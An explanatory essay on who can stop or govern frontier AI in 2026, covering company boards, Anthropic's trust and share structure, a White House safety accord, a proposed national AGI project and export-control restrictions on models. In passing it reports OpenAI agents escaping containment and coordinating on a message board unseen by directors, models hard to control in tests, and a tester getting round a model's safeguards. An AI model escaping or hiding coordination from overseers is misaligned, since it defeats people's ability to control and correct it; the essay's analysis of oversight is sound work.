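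In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever hand authority to superintelligent machines. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely do so. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less once statistics show the machine is safer. By the same reasoning, if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, keeping people in control leads to avoidable deaths.

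Rivals objected. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had been criticising what he calls a "silent consensus" that AI will increasingly run governments and companies. He told an audience at Harvard that the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

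Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also wanted meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build the next generation of AI. A second Axios article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quoted his complaint that rivals "repeat slogans like 'human control and agency'" without doing anything different in their products.

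The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, which Axios had quoted. In February he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. These statements are compatible if governing is easy to distinguish from completing a task, but some decisions involve both. For example, choosing who receives a donated liver is life-critical, and an AI might predict survival better than any doctor. But the choice is also about fairness, which people usually settle through public rules.

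Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one. The figure is rough, since Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote about it. Supporting a handover is also different from expecting one. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he feared extinction more.

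The journalist Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that Amodei's company and its rivals are all racing to build machines that can replace people, and that "No one voted for this".

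## Boards, trusts and safety staff inside AI companies

The directors of AI companies, whom the public does not elect, already have many of the powers a directing authority would need. They can dismiss the chief executive, halt training and refuse to release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual structures intended to give some of these decisions to people with no stake in the profits. In practice, those people can do little if the staff, the founders and the business partners refuse to cooperate.

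### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary to raise money from investors, capped their returns, and warned them to think of the investment almost as a donation. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. The directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so they could lawfully make decisions that cost investors money. They could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover technology from that point on. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

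On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no other explanation. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed to Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

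Nobody had the legal power to overrule the board, but the staff could still defeat it because OpenAI was worth little without them. Many also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors that valued the company at around $86 billion. Investors pressed for his return too. The staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers, had a licence to its existing technology and could afford to hire everyone. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company without staff while the same people did the same work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit overseeing them.

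The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that trust between Altman and the board had broken down and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. It found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors who could point to an obvious emergency and were willing to explain it might have kept more staff on their side, though they would still have had only a few days to do so.

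### Who can stop a release at OpenAI now

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and took about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but it appoints and can remove the company's directors.

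OpenAI's executives make the first decision about a release, with advice from an internal group of safety staff. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then overrule them by requiring further safety measures or blocking the release, even if the model passes the company's own tests. The agreements with the attorneys general also require the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The attorneys general can therefore enforce OpenAI's promises, which no outside body could do in 2023.

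The committee may be less independent than it sounds. At the time of the restructuring, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. If the committee blocked an important release and turned to the Foundation's board for support, it would mostly be appealing to the company's own directors.

Authority over releases can also come too late, because a model can do harm during testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without proper security checks.

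The same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An eventual sale could put pressure on the 2025 agreement. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the terms because its structure was lowering its price.

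### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of the company's directors. Their outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful and wanted a group of experts to gain control of the board in stages. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Since February 2026 they have had the right to elect four of its seven directors.

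The trustees cannot give orders to management. Anthropic's share-sale documents deny them any authority over daily operations or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a release that the chief executive supported, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. The directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, the step that went wrong at OpenAI.

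*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees also choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. One of the five places was empty in November. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support his view, although experience of running institutions is useful for their main job, which is to pick directors.

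An empty seat on the board itself can matter more. When loops reviewed the company's charter in early October for *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), one of the Trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. During those months, the Trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but its appointees did not make up a majority.

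It has never been easy to tell who can change or abolish the Trust. In 2023 Anthropic described a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The post also warned, with OpenAI in mind, that real power in an AI company may differ from formal power.

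A law paper that Fortune covered in June 2026 judged Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's and named the investors' supermajority power to end the arrangement as the key difference. In October, loops found no such power in the public charter, which required the Trust's consent before anyone could convert its share into an ordinary one. Any such power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

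### What Anthropic's public offering changed

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering on 26 October 2026 and completed it in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote, split among all holders | Yes |
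| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of that vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). They need very little of the company's stock to do this. Figures in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that the seven owned roughly a tenth of Anthropic when it filed, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Their special share lapses only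 after the number of them in the founders' company has stayed below three for 90 days. Anthropic warned buyers of ordinary shares that they would generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote.

Founders of technology companies often keep control in this way, but a possible conflict with a body like the Trust is more unusual. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that the company planned to let the employees' shares break ties on some issues. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and staff beat its board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, a similar alliance at Anthropic could win by voting. The arrangement could also protect the Trust, because the founders would need the employees' support and might not get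 it.

The founders also get advance notice of the Trust's own appointments, which gives them time to object but not a veto. The trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally reserve the committee's seats for independent directors, but Anthropic used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

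Anthropic's business partners have no votes but may have leverage. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, but nearly all of these stakes are useful only as investments. Suppliers' contracts matter more, since they set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used its contractual rights to pressure the company. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, and about $70.7 billion of that total falls due in the year after September 2026. It kept about $117 billion from the offering, so it could pay a year's bills during a pause, but a pause of several years would be much harder to afford.

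Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, so its directors must take account of the people its conduct affects. But those people cannot sue the directors for failing to do so, because Delaware law gives that right only to shareholders with a large enough holding. For a listed company, that means 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

### Why a plan to stop is hard to carry out

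Even directors with secure powers can halt AI development only if their company is able to stop. Raymond Arnold, a writer on AI safety, examined this problem in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023). He discussed a plan, which he associated with OpenAI among others, in which a company builds a weak AI, uses it to find ways of controlling a stronger one, and repeats the process. If the next model would be too dangerous, the company pauses until it has a better method. People argued a great deal about whether the technical steps would work, but Arnold thought they paid too little attention to the pause.

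The company first has to notice that it should stop. Warning signs may be subtle, and people are slow to recognize evidence that would force them to abandon a big project. Some employees will not believe in the danger and will look for ways around the safety rules, particularly if earlier rules turned out to be pointless.

Somebody then has to order the pause and keep it in force. Arnold, who had worked as a manager, found it hard to think while a team sat idle, waiting for instructions. If managers tell researchers to find something useful to do, they may carry on making the models more capable. If nobody has told staff what would happen to them in a pause, they will worry about their jobs, and managers will put off talking to them about it. Researchers who disagree with the decision can take what they know to a less careful company.

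Arnold therefore wanted everyone with real influence, including senior engineers, to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. He thought it had to be among a company's top three priorities, but suspected leaders had it in their top seven. He admitted he could not prove this and was relying on a decade of experience trying to change how groups behave.

Arnold's comparisons with other industries are only suggestive. A group of five hospitals reported a large fall in serious safety failures, but only after eight years of work, and he was not sure he believed the figures. Hospitals also find out fairly quickly when they have harmed a patient. A former biology laboratory worker told him that managers try to get their experiments into the lowest safety category they can argue for.

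OpenAI's experience in 2026 is better evidence. After the June alert, the company failed to notice the problem in the way Arnold had described. It halted its research model in late July, which shows that a large AI developer can stop important work. But it halted only one model, after the break-in, when the damage was already public. Arnold's main advice to founders was to stay small until they had a safety culture they trusted, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already far too large to follow it.

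### The case for leaving it to the people who build the models

Company leaders can reasonably argue that the people who work most closely with the models are the best judges of them. Staff use a model months before outsiders see it, and they know which safeguards work and which are written down but mostly not practiced. President Trump made a version of this argument in September when he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

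Anthropic also makes an argument about motives, telling investors that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founders who control the votes can turn down profitable but dangerous work without worrying that shareholders will remove them. An outside body might understand less and be easier for an impatient government or hostile bidder to influence.

Events at OpenAI support the claim about knowledge, because some staff saw warning signs well before the attack. But they lacked the authority to stop the work, and the executives who had it chose to continue. Moving decisions closer to the models would help only if it gave more power to the safety staff, who rarely have much.

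Working inside an AI company also gives people reasons to continue development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A founder who sincerely wants to avoid a catastrophe may still find it easy to believe that the next model is safe enough.

Companies also lack some of the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that no private company can match. Even an engineer who could calculate exactly how likely a model was to escape would have no special standing to decide how much of that risk everyone else should bear.

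### Pledges, employees and evaluators in 2026

Anthropic had gone further than its competitors in promising to pause training. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to do so if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October filing, in which Anthropic would welcome outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

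There is a serious argument for this, because if a careful company stops and its rivals do not, the most capable models will soon belong to less careful companies. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company's policy let its board make such changes after consulting the Trust, so the people responsible for holding Anthropic to its promise could also release the company from it. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

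Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

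Some employees were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe. Internal-only use could also leave the company with an ability that nobody else had, which is what people who fear a private singleton worry about.

More than 1,300 AI employees signed a joint letter in 2026, nearly twice as many as signed one at OpenAI in 2023. The 2023 letter had force because Microsoft was ready to hire everyone who signed it. Employees who want the whole industry to slow down cannot make a comparable threat, since moving to a rival would only speed up that rival. They could still refuse to work, and if a few hundred specialists did so at once, they would be hard to replace.

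Both companies gave access to more outsiders that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

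In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This arrangement improves on METR's six-day visit after the Hugging Face attack, because people who stay for months can learn whom to ask and can notice when staff stop following a rule. But METR's staff have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. Examiners work for a regulator that can fine a bank or close it, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR's staff can only publish what they find and hope that a director, an official or a journalist acts on it. Redactions therefore matter a good deal, since the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones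 readers need to judge how serious a problem is.

### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI developers met President Trump at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four points, or "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies promised to

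- monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- give oversight staff enough power to keep models from breaking into other systems;
- bring in outside evaluators;
- have an independent committee of the board review internal reports on how well the controls are working.

The second and fourth promises address weaknesses that OpenAI's handling of the attack exposed. An oversight team with real power might have stopped the June run, and directors who saw regular reports might have learned about the agents' message board before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

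But a board committee can be no more independent than the board itself. Anthropic already had a safety and risk committee, and the Trust had chosen both its members, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, an official in Trump's first White House. OpenAI's committee belongs to its Foundation. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace the directors who would check his decisions, so the same promise means much less there than at Anthropic.

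The White House announced no penalty for breaking the agreement and no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball pointed out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices companies' promises to consumers. The document mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Zuckerberg and Amodei both described it as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

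Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the AI race would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of the risks developers take. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress had not agreed on any.

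## A single national project and US government controls on AI companies

The promises AI companies made at the White House in September 2026 left each company in charge of its own models. Some people want the US government to take charge instead. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret under military command. A modern version would have the US government direct AGI development, at least within its own borders.

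The government has not started such a project, but in the summer of 2026 it began deciding which models companies could release and to whom. These decisions give some idea of how it might use greater powers.

### The case for one state-run project

One argument for government involvement is that it could help prevent the theft of model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to keep out a determined foreign state without government help. RAND defined five levels of security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company had yet reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A government could move the most advanced training into a few heavily guarded data centres.

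A single project would also end the race between American companies. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer got ahead. A national project with no domestic competitors could set one threshold for pausing. It would still have foreign competitors, however, and the commission proposed the project as a way to race them.

A national project would also be more accountable than a private company like the imaginary Onus. Nobody elected the heads of AI companies, but voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a project's money. However, voters can only judge what they know about. They could not hold anyone to account for the first Manhattan Project while it was running because it was secret, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

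The government might not need to buy the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can make firms accept contracts for national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a project could use this authority to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train an advanced model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

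Belfield also expected that costs would push development towards governments, because by 2030 the largest training runs might need hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford. That argument looks weaker now that Anthropic alone has about $900 billion of commitments.

### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance to work out how to make such a project less dangerous. She wants its leaders to keep measuring how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people, and to stay willing to give up on rapid AGI development if the evidence is discouraging. She also wants them to plan from the start what they will do if they succeed. They would need to use their advantage without violence and without provoking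 an attack, which she thinks may be impossible.

She proposes seven safety features, most of which borrow from existing institutions.

| Feature | What it would involve | An existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability | The channel that carries urgent intelligence to the president |
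| Pause protocols | Junior staff and the president can both stop a training run | The cord that Toyota workers pull to stop a production line |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or refuse each major step | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe | Special inspectors general for particular federal programmes |
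| Geopolitics division | Analysts follow rival countries' progress and plan for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping a future treaty | A joint US–Soviet experiment on monitoring nuclear tests in 1988 |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI can speed up AI research | OpenAI's abandoned plan to use AI for safety research |

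The last feature is the most relevant to runaway AI. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much reviewing to keep up. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

### Who could stop the work

Anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by contacting one designated colleague, who would carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in this role and, during their turn, would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the person who requested the halt would have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the case would reach the board and a senior government official a few hours later. The board would then decide whether to extend the pause or resume work.

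The president could also order a halt alone, for example if a rival country threatened war. For security, the data centre would have no outside connection, so the president would have to send the order through the same designated colleague.

An employee could misuse this power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version, in which staff could only request a halt and the compliance or risk team would quickly review the request. She thinks the stronger version is safer, because nobody can yet rule out an AI that escapes control within hours. That version might have changed how OpenAI handled the June alert, because a single worried employee could have stopped the run without first convincing others.

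The board's main power would be to withhold permission. A large majority of its members would have to agree before the project trained a model, refined it, used it internally, or gave it access to any new system. To win these votes, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is below a set limit. American nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years.

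Reactor designers can make that calculation, but nobody can yet write a full safety case for an AI much more advanced than today's, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges. Her rules would therefore probably stop the project until the science improved. She accepts this, but a president who had started the project to beat China might not, and would have a strong reason to weaken the rules just when they began to matter.

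Much would therefore depend on the board's independence. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an act of Congress to make its decisions binding. The four physicists who advised the government on using the bomb in 1945 had no such power, and many of their fellow scientists disagreed with their advice. Her model for appointments is the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. Finding the experts would be harder for AI. In a survey she cites of 111 AI specialists, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

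The board would rule only on technical safety, and elected officials would decide how the government used its AI. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, although she admits that the two kinds of decision overlap. She also plans for the possibility that a group inside the project tries to seize power, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Those measures would be little help if the president, who commands the armed forces, were the one seizing power. She leaves the wider danger of concentrated power for others to examine.

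### Why one project might make things worse

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, tentatively argues against centralising development, mainly because doing so would concentrate power in a project with no comparable rivals to check it. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would reduce racing among Western developers but might intensify the race with China. The effect on theft is also uncertain, because a government project could have better security but would be a more tempting target. They also think improving whichever arrangement emerges may be more useful than pushing for one project.

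In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against a national race to build superintelligence. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a country that is falling behind has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it succeeds. Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control the system, and the winning government would have overwhelming power over its own citizens as well as its enemies. If superintelligence would bring only a modest advantage, these dangers are smaller, but there is also less reason to race.

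Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China should both prefer mutual restraint, provided each can trust the other to keep to it. That trust would be hard to establish. In the 1946 talks on controlling atomic weapons, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the first risk, and an AI agreement would be harder to check in some ways. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but permitted and forbidden calculations leave no physical trace in a data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the US government to work on verification while it is still building AGI. One option is a chip that blocks forbidden computations. She cites an estimate that engineers could produce a convincing prototype in about 18 months.

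A government in a race can also overestimate its opponent's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate reports of German and Soviet progress had made them take more risks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, which many Americans called a "Sputnik moment", though later analysis suggested that its performance could have been predicted from existing trends. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the analysts who assess China from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. This would help, but both groups would still report to leaders who had committed a great deal of money to the race.

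### A partnership with allies

Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, increase spending according to the results, and later absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that it could be more legitimate, less threatening to other countries and harder to misuse than a purely national project. MacAskill and Hadshar see a similar advantage in a consortium of governments.

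The partnership is one of four institutions in Belfield's plan. Governments would set a legal compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Many had already set theirs at 10^26 calculations, or FLOP. Developers would eventually need approval for training runs above the threshold. An international agency would check each country's rules, and countries without acceptable rules could not import the most advanced chips, so access to chips would be the main reward for joining. Belfield says the plan would become much less attractive if developers found ways to build very capable models with less computing power or by spreading the work over many sites.

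He thinks these institutions could take years or decades to build. China would also see a partnership led by the United States as a way to make American dominance permanent, much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan. Allies would worry about giving up their own projects and having to trust Washington not to cut them off, and the events of June 2026 gave them a reason to doubt that they could.

### A voluntary review of new models

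In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking and too powerful for immediate public release. On 2 June President Trump responded with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing such models.

The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use classified tests to decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", chosen jointly with officials. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no date for public release, although news reports often described the 30 days as the period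 before one. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner, so a few favoured companies could keep a model to themselves indefinitely.

The review is about hacking and has little to do with whether people can still correct or stop AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. In the order, Trump also ruled out any compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model, but ten days later his Commerce Department made Anthropic apply for one.

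### How the Commerce Department took two models offline

According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic showed the government its next model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The company then released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

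The two sides disagreed about why. David Sacks, who had led the White House's work on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, that the government already knew about them, and that other public models could find them too.

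Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the government published no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on officials' own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not carried out the formal review they would give a licence application, and that the rules did not require one.

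Anthropic's poor relations with the government made the decision look worse. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. When the June letter arrived, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Because it had not published its reasons or set a common standard, people outside the government could not tell whether it was acting for safety or to punish Anthropic. Officials may have been right about the danger, and these events do not prove that they acted out of spite.

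After about two and a half weeks of negotiation, the department eased the controls. Fable 5 returned more widely than Mythos 5, according to Lee, Ramsden and Loring (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approvals as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks PYMNTS quoted from Politico.

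On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad release. The same day, OpenAI's agents, some running on a version of GPT-5.6, began the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack. Officials had spent two weeks controlling who could use the model outside the company, but the danger at that moment came from how OpenAI was using its models internally. Internal use would at least have required approval from Hastings-Woodhouse's board.

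### What rules applied, and who could appeal

The Commerce Department has long used private letters to tell individual companies that they need a licence for particular exports, most often chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the Anthropic directive unprecedented in its breadth. The department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

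It is unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer abroad sends a question to a computer in the United States and receives an answer, but the model's weights never leave the country. American rules do treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the rules did not already cover it.

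The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. Rozenshtein also thinks some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, and he considers the legal basis plausible. The Harvard essay expresses more doubt, partly because the department applied a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, such as Russia and China, to foreigners from all countries.

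A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The 2018 export control law makes such cases difficult because it exempts most decisions from the general statute that people use to sue federal agencies. A challenger has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Courts can still protect a company, and one had blocked the Pentagon's earlier sanctions against Anthropic with a preliminary injunction, according to the digital rights group EFF. But a developer has good reason to negotiate instead if it will soon need the officials it would be suing to approve its next model.

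OpenAI had even less to appeal against, because it had agreed to a request and there was no order for a judge to review. Trump's executive order also gives nobody rights they could enforce in court. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

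The policy analyst Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (Center for American Progress, August 2026) that this amounts to a licensing system, although Congress never passed a licensing law. When he wrote, the administration had reportedly just finished its voluntary framework and refused to publish it. Conner warns that secret rules could let officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's product to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He does not claim that either has happened.

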